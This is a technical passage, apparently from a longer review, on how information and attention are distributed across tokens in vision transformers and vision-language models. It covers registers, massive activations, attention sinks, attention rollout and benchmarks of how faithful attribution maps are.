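Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models discard the content of redundant patches and use those positions to store information about the whole image. The results for aircraft and cars strongly support this. On ImageNet the gap is only three points, mainly because ordinary tokens do so well. One random ordinary patch token, which may well come from the background, is enough to pick the right class out of 1,000 for two-thirds of photographs. So ordinary patch tokens carry a good deal of information about the rest of the picture as well as their local content.

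### Registers

Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to give the model other positions for this storage:

1. The model cuts up the image and projects the patches as usual.
2. It adds a few extra vectors, the registers, to the sequence. Their starting values are the same for every image, and training sets them, as it does for the class token.
3. All the tokens pass through the layers together, so patches, class token and registers can draw on one another.
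4. After the last layer, the model discards the registers. Only the class token and the patch tokens serve as output.

When the team trained models with registers from scratch, no high-norm tokens remained among the patches. A single register was enough to remove the visible spots, and the four they normally used added less than 2 per cent to the computation. The registers took over the role of the high-norm tokens. In a test on aircraft types, a high-norm patch token gave 73.3 per cent accuracy in a model without registers, and the register gave 71.1 per cent in a model with one. With registers, LOST found objects in DINOv2 features far more often, and its score on one collection rose from 35.3 to 55.4. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

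Registers repair a few per cent of the positions on a map, while the information at the other positions stays about as local as before. Position probes on ordinary tokens scored 66.3 per cent in a model without registers and 65.8 per cent in one with four.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided the expense of retraining a large model by editing the activations of a few neurons (single units inside the MLP). They traced the long (high-norm) vectors in an OpenCLIP model to the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the affected patches. They then searched the early layers for the ten neurons most active at those positions. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a position they chose and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen position, and they could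 arrange high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. The same edit on random neurons had little effect.

Jiang and colleagues then appended an extra token of zeros to the sequence and moved the high norms there. This untrained register raised DINOv2's LOST score from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model with trained registers. Switching the neurons off instead reduced OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 per cent, so the model needs these activations somewhere.

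Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues gives the best evidence that a patch's content is lost when its token becomes high-norm. Writing in an image can easily make CLIP misclassify it. In a set of photographs with a wrong label written over the object, CLIP predicted the written label 50.5 per cent of the time. When they moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, this fell to 7.5 per cent, about the same as the 7.6 per cent they got by painting over the writing in the image.

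### Information about the image, or a constant?

Language models have a similar phenomenon, which suggests a different explanation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few components of the hidden states are far larger than the rest. They call a component massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in the hidden states of a short text met this definition. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts and varied little.

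Setting these few values to zero in one layer lowered the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their averages left it almost unchanged (68.95 per cent before, 68.94 after). The values therefore contain no information about the particular text, and the model uses them as a constant, like the intercept in a regression.

Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in CLIP and DINOv2, but not in MAE. The same two interventions had similar effects in CLIP. In DINOv2 models with registers, they replaced the registers' hidden states after every layer with averages over 10,000 images, and the largest model's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0 per cent. If registers only hold constants, they cannot be gathering information about the image, which is what Darcet and colleagues believe they do.

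Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, largely reconcile the two views. In the largest DINOv2 model, the hidden state of the highest-norm register has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. A few huge components dominate that measure, so the hidden state can seem almost independent of the image even if the other components vary. For example, if two vectors share a component of length 100 and each also has a remainder of length 3.3, unrelated to the other's, their cosine similarity is 10,000/(10,000 + 3.3²) = 0.9989. The normalisation before the attention step shrinks the huge components, so attention can still use the rest.

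Lappe and Giese then restricted the class token's last attention step to either the patches or the registers. In the two smaller models, the patches alone almost reproduced the full result. In the largest model, the registers came closer to the full result than the patches did. A clean map over the patches of such a model may therefore leave out most of what determines its image-level output. Registers can hold both a constant and information about the image. Sun and colleagues' result still shows that the model can classify images without that image information in the registers, perhaps because the same information reaches the class token through other positions.

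*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, October 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to examine what both kinds of token contain. It reports that register features correspond to high-level concepts, while features from high-norm patch tokens correspond mostly to texture and background. Removing the five most active features reduced similarity to the model's normal representation by 48.17 per cent for registers and 0.31 per cent for high-norm tokens.

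The study is weaker evidence than these numbers make it seem. It uses the small DINOv2, in which Darcet and colleagues saw no separate high-norm group, and selects the 2.37 per cent of patch tokens with the highest norms at layer 8. These may be ordinary background patches, in which case one would expect to find texture. Removing the five least active register features also did almost as much damage, 47.05 per cent. According to one of the study's figures, each token has only six active features. If Varma and colleagues chose among those six, the five most active and the five least active have at least four features in common.

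They also replaced registers with their averages, and similarity fell by about half after they replaced two of the four. This is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' test of the small model, where holding all four registers at fixed values lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Similarity and accuracy are different measures, but neither study explains the difference in results.

### Which models are affected?

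*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original tests on more models. It confirmed the results for the largest DINOv2 but found that a model's size is a poor predictor of whether it has high-norm tokens. Some small models, such as OpenCLIP-B and the smallest DeiT3 (a ViT trained to classify), have them, while DINO and the two smaller DINOv2 models do not. A bright spot in an attention map also doesn't always indicate a high norm, since some patches in DINOv2-L receive a lot of attention without having unusually long vectors.

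For the probes, Baxevanakis and colleagues compared the longest 2 per cent of each model's tokens with the rest. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary tokens and the second for the longest ones. Patch sizes differ between models, so the pixel errors are comparable only within a row:

| Model | Position correct | Pixel error | ImageNet class correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
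| DINOv2-S | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

Swin and PVT, which progressively merge patches into coarser grids, do not follow the pattern. Swin's longest tokens retain slightly more pixel information than its other tokens, and PVT's are less useful for classification than its others. PVT's perfect score for position is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe would also get that score if the longest tokens always fell in the same place.

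A linear probe on the final hidden states of ordinary tokens in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M finds the right position only about 7 per cent of the time. In OpenCLIP-B, its guesses are off by 3.9 patches on average, compared with 5.4 for always guessing the centre of the image. A model can therefore lose most of the readily accessible information about position at all its patches, including those with normal norms, which matters to anyone who draws maps.

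Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute DINOv2's better scores to iBOT, a part of its training that applies a loss to individual patches. iBOT hides some patches from the model and trains it to predict what a slowly updated copy of the model outputs at those positions when given the whole image. These targets are learned vectors rather than pixels. DINOv2 also differs from the other models in many ways besides this loss.

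Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, training ViTs of four sizes with and without iBOT. Their first test measured how well a linear model could recover colour, edges and texture from a patch token. Their second checked whether patch tokens from an enlarged crop of an image best matched tokens from the same region of the full image.

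In the two smaller sizes, iBOT barely changed how well appearance could be recovered but made matching much worse. When two similar dogs overlapped in a video, a model with iBOT was more likely to confuse them. In the two larger sizes, matching held up or improved, but all six measures of appearance fell in the last layer. So a patch token can be easy to match to its region but contain little information about what the region looks like, or contain that information but be hard to match.

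Long training can also weaken locality. *DINOv3* (2025) compares the output at one patch with the outputs at all the others. After 200,000 training steps, similarity was high mainly around the chosen patch. By 600,000 steps, many irrelevant patches had become similar to it, and patch tokens had moved closer to the class token. *DINOv3* counters this with Gram anchoring, an added loss that regulates the similarities between patches. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, blame unrestricted attention combined with coarse training targets, which together let a model use background patches as a shortcut to the meaning of the whole image. If they are right, registers address only one symptom of this shortcut.

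### First tokens, full stops and commas

In a language model, a researcher can usually guess where the unusual positions are by looking at the text. Sun and colleagues sort models into three groups by where massive activations occur. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token, whatever it is. In Llama 2 7B, they also occur at the first full stop or line break. In the third group, which includes Llama 2 70B, they also occur at other punctuation and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

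Which tokens have massive activations still varies from model to model. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop rather than the first token. If the text begins with the model's special start marker, they move to the marker.

A causal mask makes the first token a natural place for a constant, because it is the only token every position can attend to. Punctuation is also convenient because it is frequent and the model loses little by overwriting it. In a ViT, every position can attend to every other, so no patch has the first token's advantage, and no patch has a fixed identity as a punctuation mark does. Massive activations therefore appear at different patches in different images, though always in the same components of the vector. A ViT with registers behaves more like a language model. In the largest DINOv2 with registers, Sun and colleagues found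 massive activations only at the third register.

Punctuation can also store information about the text. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. The model had to predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. The team used activation patching to swap in activations from a story with the opposite feelings, while holding the attention weights fixed. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 38 per cent when they patched the phrases describing those feelings but not the commas after them, and by 37 per cent when they patched only the two commas.

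The model relied more on punctuation when the phrase was further away. With no filler text after the phrases, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases. With 22 tokens of filler, it had 1.15 times the effect.

Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews that the model had classified correctly. When they removed the direction that encodes sentiment from all tokens, accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent, nearly half of the full drop. They studied only sentiment, in fairly small models, so other kinds of information may behave differently.

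A comma's hidden state can therefore describe the clause before it, just as the last piece of a split word can represent the whole word. The causal mask limits such a token to summarising the preceding text, whereas a high-norm patch token can describe the entire image. Displaced information is also easier to notice in text than in images. If a sentiment map highlights a comma, the reader knows that the comma itself has no sentiment, but if a map of an image highlights a patch of sky, the result appears to be about the sky.

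### What to check before reading a map

A per-patch map shows where the model holds information. Reading it as a map of the image too requires evidence that the positions have kept their local content in that model and at that layer. The easiest check is to plot the norms of the patch tokens over a few hundred images and look for a separate group with very high norms. Selecting the top 2 per cent doesn't show whether such a group exists, because it picks out patches in any model. If there is a separate group, one should leave those patches out of the map or repeat the analysis with trained or untrained registers. A plot of the attention each patch receives will catch cases like DINOv2-L.

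A normal norm is not enough to show that a token keeps its patch's information, as OpenCLIP-B's ordinary tokens demonstrate. The next check is to train linear probes for position and pixels at the layer in question, comparing the position probe with a baseline that always guesses the centre. If the map is meant to tell one object from another, Weng and colleagues' crop test is more relevant than the pixel probe. If it is meant to explain the model's prediction for the whole image, Lappe and Giese's test should come first, because patches may contribute little to that prediction in a large model with registers.

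## Can attention over patches be read like attention over words?

If a patch of sky can hold a summary of the whole picture, a class token that attends heavily to that patch may not be using information about the sky. Attention over words has the same problem, since a comma can carry the sentiment of a clause. Attention maps also have other problems, and some depend on the attention mask, which usually differs between text models and image models.

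### From attention weights to rollout

Each attention step runs several computations side by side, called heads. In every head, token *i* has a query vector *q*ᵢ, a key vector *k*ᵢ and a value vector *v*ᵢ, all computed from its hidden state. With *d* for the number of components in a query or key, the weight with which token *i* draws on token *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

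and the head's output at token *i* is Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. The first formula, the softmax function, is the same for patches and for subwords.

An attention map shows only the weights *a*, but a token with a large weight adds little to the output if its value vector is short. ViT-B/16, the base-sized ViT with 16-pixel patches, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 maps per image to choose from. From the second layer on, the weights apply to hidden states that already mix information from several tokens.

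Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout first averages the heads of each layer into one matrix *W*. A layer adds its attention output to the vector that was already there, so rollout then averages *W* with the identity matrix *I*, which links each token to itself. Finally it multiplies the results across all *L* layers:

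*A* = ½*W* + ½*I*

*R* = *A*(layer *L*) × … × *A*(layer 2) × *A*(layer 1)

Row *i* of *R* estimates how much each input token contributes to the final hidden state of token *i*. Researchers first used rollout on language tasks and later extended it to vision, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes. In a ViT, they take the row for the class token, arrange its patch weights in a grid and overlay the grid on the image.

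Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text encoder that read a sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the class token's weights in the last layer averaged 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout.

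The result did not carry over well to a second text model. Measured against gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each input token, rollout scored 0.54 in the small encoder but only 0.13 in DistilBERT, a larger pretrained encoder fine-tuned to classify sentiment. Raw attention scored 0.09 in DistilBERT, only slightly lower than rollout.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. Its scores matched gradients slightly better than rollout's did, but the computation can grow with the fourth power of the number of tokens. At that rate, 196 patches need about 70,000 times as much computation as 12 words. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), left attention flow out of their experiments because of the computation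 it needs.

### What the mask does to rollout

A model with three tokens is enough to show the effect of the mask. Suppose every token spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can draw on. Under a causal mask, the rows of *W* are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Averaging with the identity gives the rows of *A*:

- token 1: (1, 0, 0)
- token 2: (¼, ¾, 0)
- token 3: (⅙, ⅙, ⅔)

With two such layers, the last token's row of *R* is a blend of these three rows, with the last row's own entries as the blending weights:

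⅙ × (1, 0, 0) + ⅙ × (¼, ¾, 0) + ⅔ × (⅙, ⅙, ⅔) = (0.32, 0.24, 0.44)

With bidirectional attention, every row of *W* is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The last token's row of *A* is still (⅙, ⅙, ⅔), but the two-layer result is (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). The last token attends in exactly the same way in both models. The difference arises because, under the causal mask, token 2 has taken part of its content from token 1, while token 1 can take nothing from token 2. More layers make the difference much larger:

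| Rollout for the last token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, 2 layers | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Bidirectional, 2 layers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Causal, 12 layers | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Bidirectional, 12 layers | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When tokens have no content and no head prefers one to another, the causal mask alone moves nearly all the rollout weight to the first token, whereas bidirectional attention produces a flat map. Abnar and Zuidema, who worked only with encoders, warned about this bias and advised correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to before applying rollout to a decoder.

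Wu and colleagues, in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), proved a general version for causal attention without the link from each token to itself. As layers are added, every token's context converges exponentially on the first token, whatever the text is about. Real language models do not behave this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the discrepancy to how rollout treats the vector that each layer passes on unchanged. They replace the fixed half with a weight *λ* that differs between layers and that they estimate from the model itself:

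*A* = (1 − *λ*)*I* + *λW*

When *λ* is small, a layer mostly preserves the information already in each token, which favours recent tokens. Position encodings that give more weight to nearby tokens have the same effect. Because the mask favours tokens near the start, the combined result is often a U-shaped profile, with the least weight in the middle of the text.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared such profiles with the measured influence of tokens at each position, in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance from the measured influence was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.09 for theirs, and the fixed half did about as badly as the attention-only theory. A standard rollout map of a language model therefore partly reflects word order. Their theory fits averages over many texts well, but this doesn't show that the method finds the right words in any one text. For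 models with rotary position encodings, the most common kind today, their calculation also includes the value vectors. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) makes the more basic objection that attention-based methods, including rollout, show only how information is routed inside the model, not how a token influences the prediction.

### Why some tokens collect attention

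Because softmax weights must sum to one, a head cannot give every token a weight of zero. Suppose a head responds to a pattern that is absent from the input, so all ten tokens score 0. Each receives a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant value vectors to the hidden state. If one token scores 6 instead, its weight is e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 0.98. If that token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

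An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes the requirement that attention weights sum to one as a widely discussed explanation for sinks. That explanation fits one observation the survey reports from ViTs, that patches with very high attention tend to have small value vectors.

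In causal language models, sinks usually form on the first token, the only one that all the others can attend to. The survey cites a finding that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads. In Llama 2 7B, the first two layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and the sink dominates in later layers.

In ViTs, sinks form on patches with little information, many of which are the high-norm tokens that registers replace. Su and colleagues attribute this to the missing causal mask. Evidence from BERT supports this explanation, since BERT processes subwords as Llama does but has no causal mask, and its sinks are not confined to the start of the sequence. BERT's early heads attend heavily to the class token, its middle-layer heads to the separator token, and its deep heads to full stops and commas. These tokens often receive more than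 half of a head's attention.

The kind of token still affects how easily an attention map can be read, because an attention sink is easier to recognise on a comma than on a patch of wall. Registers move the sink in an image model to a position outside the picture rather than removing it.

*Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of mask in one transformer, GenLIP. The model receives the patches of an image followed by the subwords of its caption, and learns to predict the caption. Patches attend to one another in both directions, while each subword attends to all the patches and to the subwords before it. In a version with ordinary attention, the first token of the sequence, an image patch, received most of the attention, and both the other patches and the text attended to it.

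Fang and colleagues explain this as a shortcut. Bidirectional attention lets a few patches collect a summary of the whole image, and text tokens can then use that summary. The other patches lose detail, and the model becomes worse at classifying images. This explains why a sink would form among the patches but not why it forms on the first one, since the mask makes all patches equally available. The shortcut explanation also differs from the softmax explanation, in which the sink contributes almost nothing. An attention map cannot show which explanation is right, because it leaves out the value vectors.

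Their remedy is a gate, which multiplies each head's output by values between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token's own hidden state. This lets a head add nothing without needing a sink. In a comparison of 27-layer models, the gate reduced attention to the first token from both patches and text, and in the deeper layers the text drew more on the image. The softmax explanation predicts this, although a gate might also block the shortcut. Without the gate, a map of GenLIP's attention would tend to highlight the same corner of every picture.

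### Is attention an explanation?

An attention map without sinks may still fail to explain a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that attention weights are not faithful explanations, since shuffling them often leaves the prediction unchanged. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that this depends on what one means by an explanation. Both papers were about text models. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) summarises a 2022 review of the debate by Bibal and colleagues as holding that attention may not be *the* explanation of a model's behaviour but can be *an* explanation.

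Much of the disagreement comes from using two different standards. A map is faithful if the inputs it marks as important drive the model's output, and plausible if it agrees with what people would expect. The shuffling result bears only on faithfulness. One possible cause is that the hidden states at different positions have come to contain much the same information, so it hardly matters which of them a head attends to. Abnar and Zuidema suggested this cause for the nearly uniform weights they found above the third layer of their text encoder. It could apply to images too, since one random patch token from DINOv2 is enough to classify two-thirds of ImageNet photographs.

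Attention maps look plausible much more easily over images than over text. A reader who sees a large weight on "of" will suspect something is wrong, but almost any compact blob near the middle of a photograph looks sensible, because the main object is usually there. Researchers also enlarge the 14 × 14 grid of weights to the size of the photograph and overlay the two, so the sharp outlines in the result come from the photograph, not the model.

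A heat map can hit the labelled object by chance. In the 1,000 ImageNet photographs used in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a random point falls inside the box around the object 61 per cent of the time. A heat map that resembles the picture is no evidence that the model used the highlighted pixels. Even a map that outlines a boat perfectly may be unfaithful, because the model may have recognised the boat by the water around it.

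### Tests of faithfulness on vision transformers

Rollout uses no information from the output layer, so it gives the same map for every class. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, it cannot show separately what supports each answer. Chefer and colleagues addressed this with relevance propagation, which passes the score of one class backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. They combined these relevance scores with gradients in every attention head, removed negative contributions and combined the layers into a map for that class. AttnLRP (2024) is a later relevance propagation method with new rules for softmax and matrix products.

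Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, compared rollout and Chefer and colleagues' method with two newer ones on ViT-B/16. AGCAM combines attention with gradients, and BiCAM, which is Su and Luo's own, also uses the value vectors and keeps negative contributions. They blanked out the 196 patches one by one, first from the most to the least important according to the map, then in the opposite order. If the map is faithful, performance falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the difference between the areas under the two curves, and a random order would give about zero:

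| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout contains some information about what the model uses. It falls much further behind on VOC and COCO, where the test images contain objects of two classes, as expected for a map that ignores the class.

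Su and Luo's results also show that a more faithful map can outline the object less well. They measured the overlap between map and object by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.36 and relevance propagation 0.20, although relevance propagation ranked higher for faithfulness. Relevance propagation marked a small area, 91 per cent of which lay on the object, but this covered only 22 per cent of the object.

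The same conflict appears within BiCAM, which has a setting that controls how evenly it spreads the attention weights. On VOC, a more even spread raised faithfulness from 0.46 to 0.49 but lowered the overlap from 0.37 to 0.21. Su and Luo kept the setting with the better overlap. That may well be reasonable for locating objects, but the map with the best outline may not be the most faithful one.

Nishankar and colleagues ran a broader benchmark, with 13 methods on eight image models. They could apply rollout only to ViT-B/16, because the others have no class token that attends to the whole image. The table compares it with AttnLRP, with Grad-CAM (which weights a layer's features by the gradients of the class score) and with RISE (which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on that score). "Peak on object" is the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside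 the object's box. "Instability" measures how much the map changes after a slight change to the image. The last column measures how well the map's values match the changes in output when parts of the image are altered:

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Peak on object | Instability | Faithfulness Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 | −0.120 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.013 |
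| RISE | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.089 |

Rollout is the most stable of all 13 methods on this model, but its peak falls on the object hardly more often than a random point would. Nishankar and colleagues describe its maps as nearly flat, which probably explains both results. A completely flat map would be perfectly stable. The three-token example also leads us to expect flattening after twelve bidirectional layers, though real attention is not uniform.

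The faithfulness column is weaker evidence. Rollout has the lowest of the 13 scores (−0.120), but the analysis comparing methods across the eight models excluded rollout and found no statistically significant differences on this measure after correction for multiple tests. A second measure, Faithfulness Correlation, did not separate the methods clearly, since they all scored between −0.072 and 0.085 while scores for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. Su and Luo's test separates the methods much more clearly, perhaps because it removes whole patches, the units that the model processes.

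### Agreement with human gaze

Ayyar and colleagues measured faithfulness and agreement with people separately. They compared seven methods, two of them their own. The simpler one, RFEM, follows rollout but keeps the heads separate and retains only the weights that stand out within each. RFEM-Class adds gradients for a chosen class. To measure faithfulness, they altered the image in order of importance and in reverse, much as Su and Luo did. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, AttnLRP scored highest at 8.69, followed by RFEM-Class at 8.33 and RFEM at 8.05. RFEM beat rollout even though both use only attention weights, so some of rollout's weakness probably comes from averaging the heads.

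The comparison with people used 284 photographs of Mexican buildings. Other researchers had recorded where people looked while trying to identify the architectural style, and the model classified the same kind of image. AttnLRP's maps were the least similar to the human ones among the seven methods, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 1 means identical. Rollout scored 0.65 and RFEM-Class 0.67. But on the faithfulness test for this collection, AttnLRP (0.90) was almost level with RFEM-Class (0.92), and no other method exceeded 0.68.

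So one of the most faithful methods was the least similar to human gaze, but the pattern is not consistent. AttnLRP came last on the same buildings in another faithfulness test, which starts from an empty image and restores the most important pixels first. It scored 0.55, against 0.85 for rollout. On 1,000 photographs from the SALICON collection, AttnLRP tied for the highest similarity to human attention, but SALICON records where people pointed with a mouse rather than where their eyes moved.

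Part of the agreement with gaze could also arise because the maps and people's gaze both tend towards the centre of the picture. In their faithfulness comparison, Ayyar and colleagues included a map with a single spot in the middle. It scored 1.26 on ImageNet, better than the 0.02 of a random map but far below AttnLRP. They didn't include this baseline in their gaze comparison, so we can't tell how much better the methods match gaze than a central spot would.

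Ayyar and colleagues reasonably defend gaze as a measure of how easily people can interpret a map, but it is a poor way to detect a model that relies on the wrong evidence. If a model had learned to recognise colonial buildings by the trees planted around them, a faithful map would highlight the trees and agree badly with the gaze of people studying the façade, while a map that matched their gaze would not show that the model relied on the trees.

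## In a model that reads both, does attention show which part of the image it used?

In a vision-language model, the words of a question can attend to the visual tokens, so researchers can map how strongly each word attends to each part of the image. Engineers use these maps to choose a region to enlarge or visual tokens to drop. Some researchers also add up the attention weights on all the visual tokens to judge whether the model relied on the image at all, but that sum depends heavily on how many tokens each input has.

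### How much attention is a lot?

LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 visual tokens. If the text has 40 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all 616 gives the image 576/616 = 93.5 per cent. Now suppose that the image gets only 50 per cent, and that one text token is a sink that takes 45 per cent by itself. Whether the model "ignores the image" then depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Image | Text | Result |
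|---|---|---|---|
| Total attention | 50% | 50% | Equal |
| Average per token | 0.087% | 1.25% | Text gets 14 times as much |
| Average per token, without the text sink | 0.087% | 0.13% | Text gets 1.5 times as much |

All three rows describe the same attention weights. The assumed sink is not unusually large. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* that a single text token received between 49 and 77 per cent of the attention from the question's tokens in seven current VLMs.

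Resolution changes the baseline too. Gemma 4 can represent the same photograph with 70 or 1,120 visual tokens. If there are also 40 text tokens, attention spread evenly over all the tokens would give the image 64 per cent in the first case and 97 per cent in the second.

Evenly spread attention is also a poor standard for how much a model should use an image. A question about one street sign may need only four of the 576 visual tokens. A model could give the image 5 per cent of its attention, all of it on the sign, and answer correctly from those tokens. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reports that VLMs give images too little attention compared with text, a claim that has no definite meaning without a stated baseline.

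### The same patches for every question

Kang and colleagues mapped the attention from single text tokens to the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The maps for "knife" and "cup" each highlighted patches relevant to the word, but they also had bright spots on irrelevant patches, in the same places for both words.

The hidden states at these positions had massive activations in the same two components as the start-of-text token, the language model's usual sink, so Kang and colleagues called them visual attention sinks. They identified the sinks by dividing the size of those components by the root mean square of the whole vector and setting a threshold of 20. The sinks lay mostly in the background, and masking them had little effect on performance.

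How much attention depends on the question varies with depth. In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) asked several VLMs different questions about the same picture and compared the 5 per cent of visual tokens that received the most attention in each layer. In the early and late layers, these were largely the same tokens for every question. In the middle layers, attention moved to the part of the picture the question was about, such as the menu board for the price of an espresso or the wall clock for the time. Averaging attention over all layers mixes the two patterns.

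### What turns an image token into a sink

Zhang and colleagues looked for visual sinks in ten VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma 4 and Pixtral families. They used V*, a test with questions about small details in large photographs. The test marks the relevant object with a box that covers only 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of the image tokens.

They considered only in-image attention, the part of the question's attention that goes to the image. An image token counted as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the share it would get if in-image attention were spread evenly. This threshold also depends on token count. It is 3 per cent of in-image attention for Qwen3-VL, which uses roughly 3,300 image tokens on V*, and 9 per cent for Gemma 4, which uses 1,080.

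In seven of the ten models, sinks received between 24 and 81 per cent of in-image attention at the layer where they were strongest. In the other three, they received at most 12 per cent.

To find out what the sinks have in common, the team compared the tokens' key vectors. With *k* for an image token's key, *t* for the text sink's key and *m* for the mean key of all image tokens, they computed

*c* = cosine similarity of (*k* − *m*) and (*t* − *m*)

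Subtracting *m* removes whatever all image keys share. In the full-attention models with sinks, the median *c* was between 0.95 and 1.00 for visual sinks and stayed near 0 for other image tokens. So a visual sink is an image token whose key points the same way as the text sink's key.

Zhang and colleagues compared this criterion with five others using AUC, the probability that a random sink scores higher than a random other token. The criterion's lowest AUC across the seven models was 99.0 per cent. The length of the hidden state, which massive activations increase, worked well in some models but fell to 25 per cent in the smallest Gemma 4, worse than guessing. A high AUC does not guarantee that a measure can identify individual sinks, because even at 99 per cent, about ten ordinary tokens in an image of 1,080 tokens would rank above a typical sink.

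Two interventions suggest that the key's direction causes the attention. The team carried them out on 20 images, at one layer of each of four models:

- In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys cut their share of in-image attention from 68 per cent to zero. Removing a random direction left it at 66 per cent.
- Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their combined share from almost nothing to between 91 and 97 per cent in the four models.

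### Removing the sinks from the map

The same idea gives a way to clean an attention map. Zhang and colleagues select the image tokens with *c* above 0.5 and change their keys along a single direction. With *u* for the text sink's key scaled to length one, and *M* for the median of *k*·*u* over all image tokens:

*k*(new) = *k* − (*k*·*u* − *M*)*u*

The procedure removes only the part of the token's key that attracts unusually high attention, and keeps the rest of the key and the value vector. If more than 2 per cent of a layer's image tokens exceed the threshold, the procedure doesn't change that layer.

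In the table, "contribution" is the length of the vector that the sinks add to the attention output, relative to the length of the whole output. "Top patch in box" is the share of images in which the most-attended image token lies on the target, averaged over the layers the team examined. The last two columns show values before and after the edit:

| Model | Sinks' share of in-image attention | Sinks' contribution | Top patch in box | Accuracy |
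|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0.11 | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0.13 | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0.03 | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0.16 | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2% | 0.01 | 59%, no edit needed | 70% → 71% |
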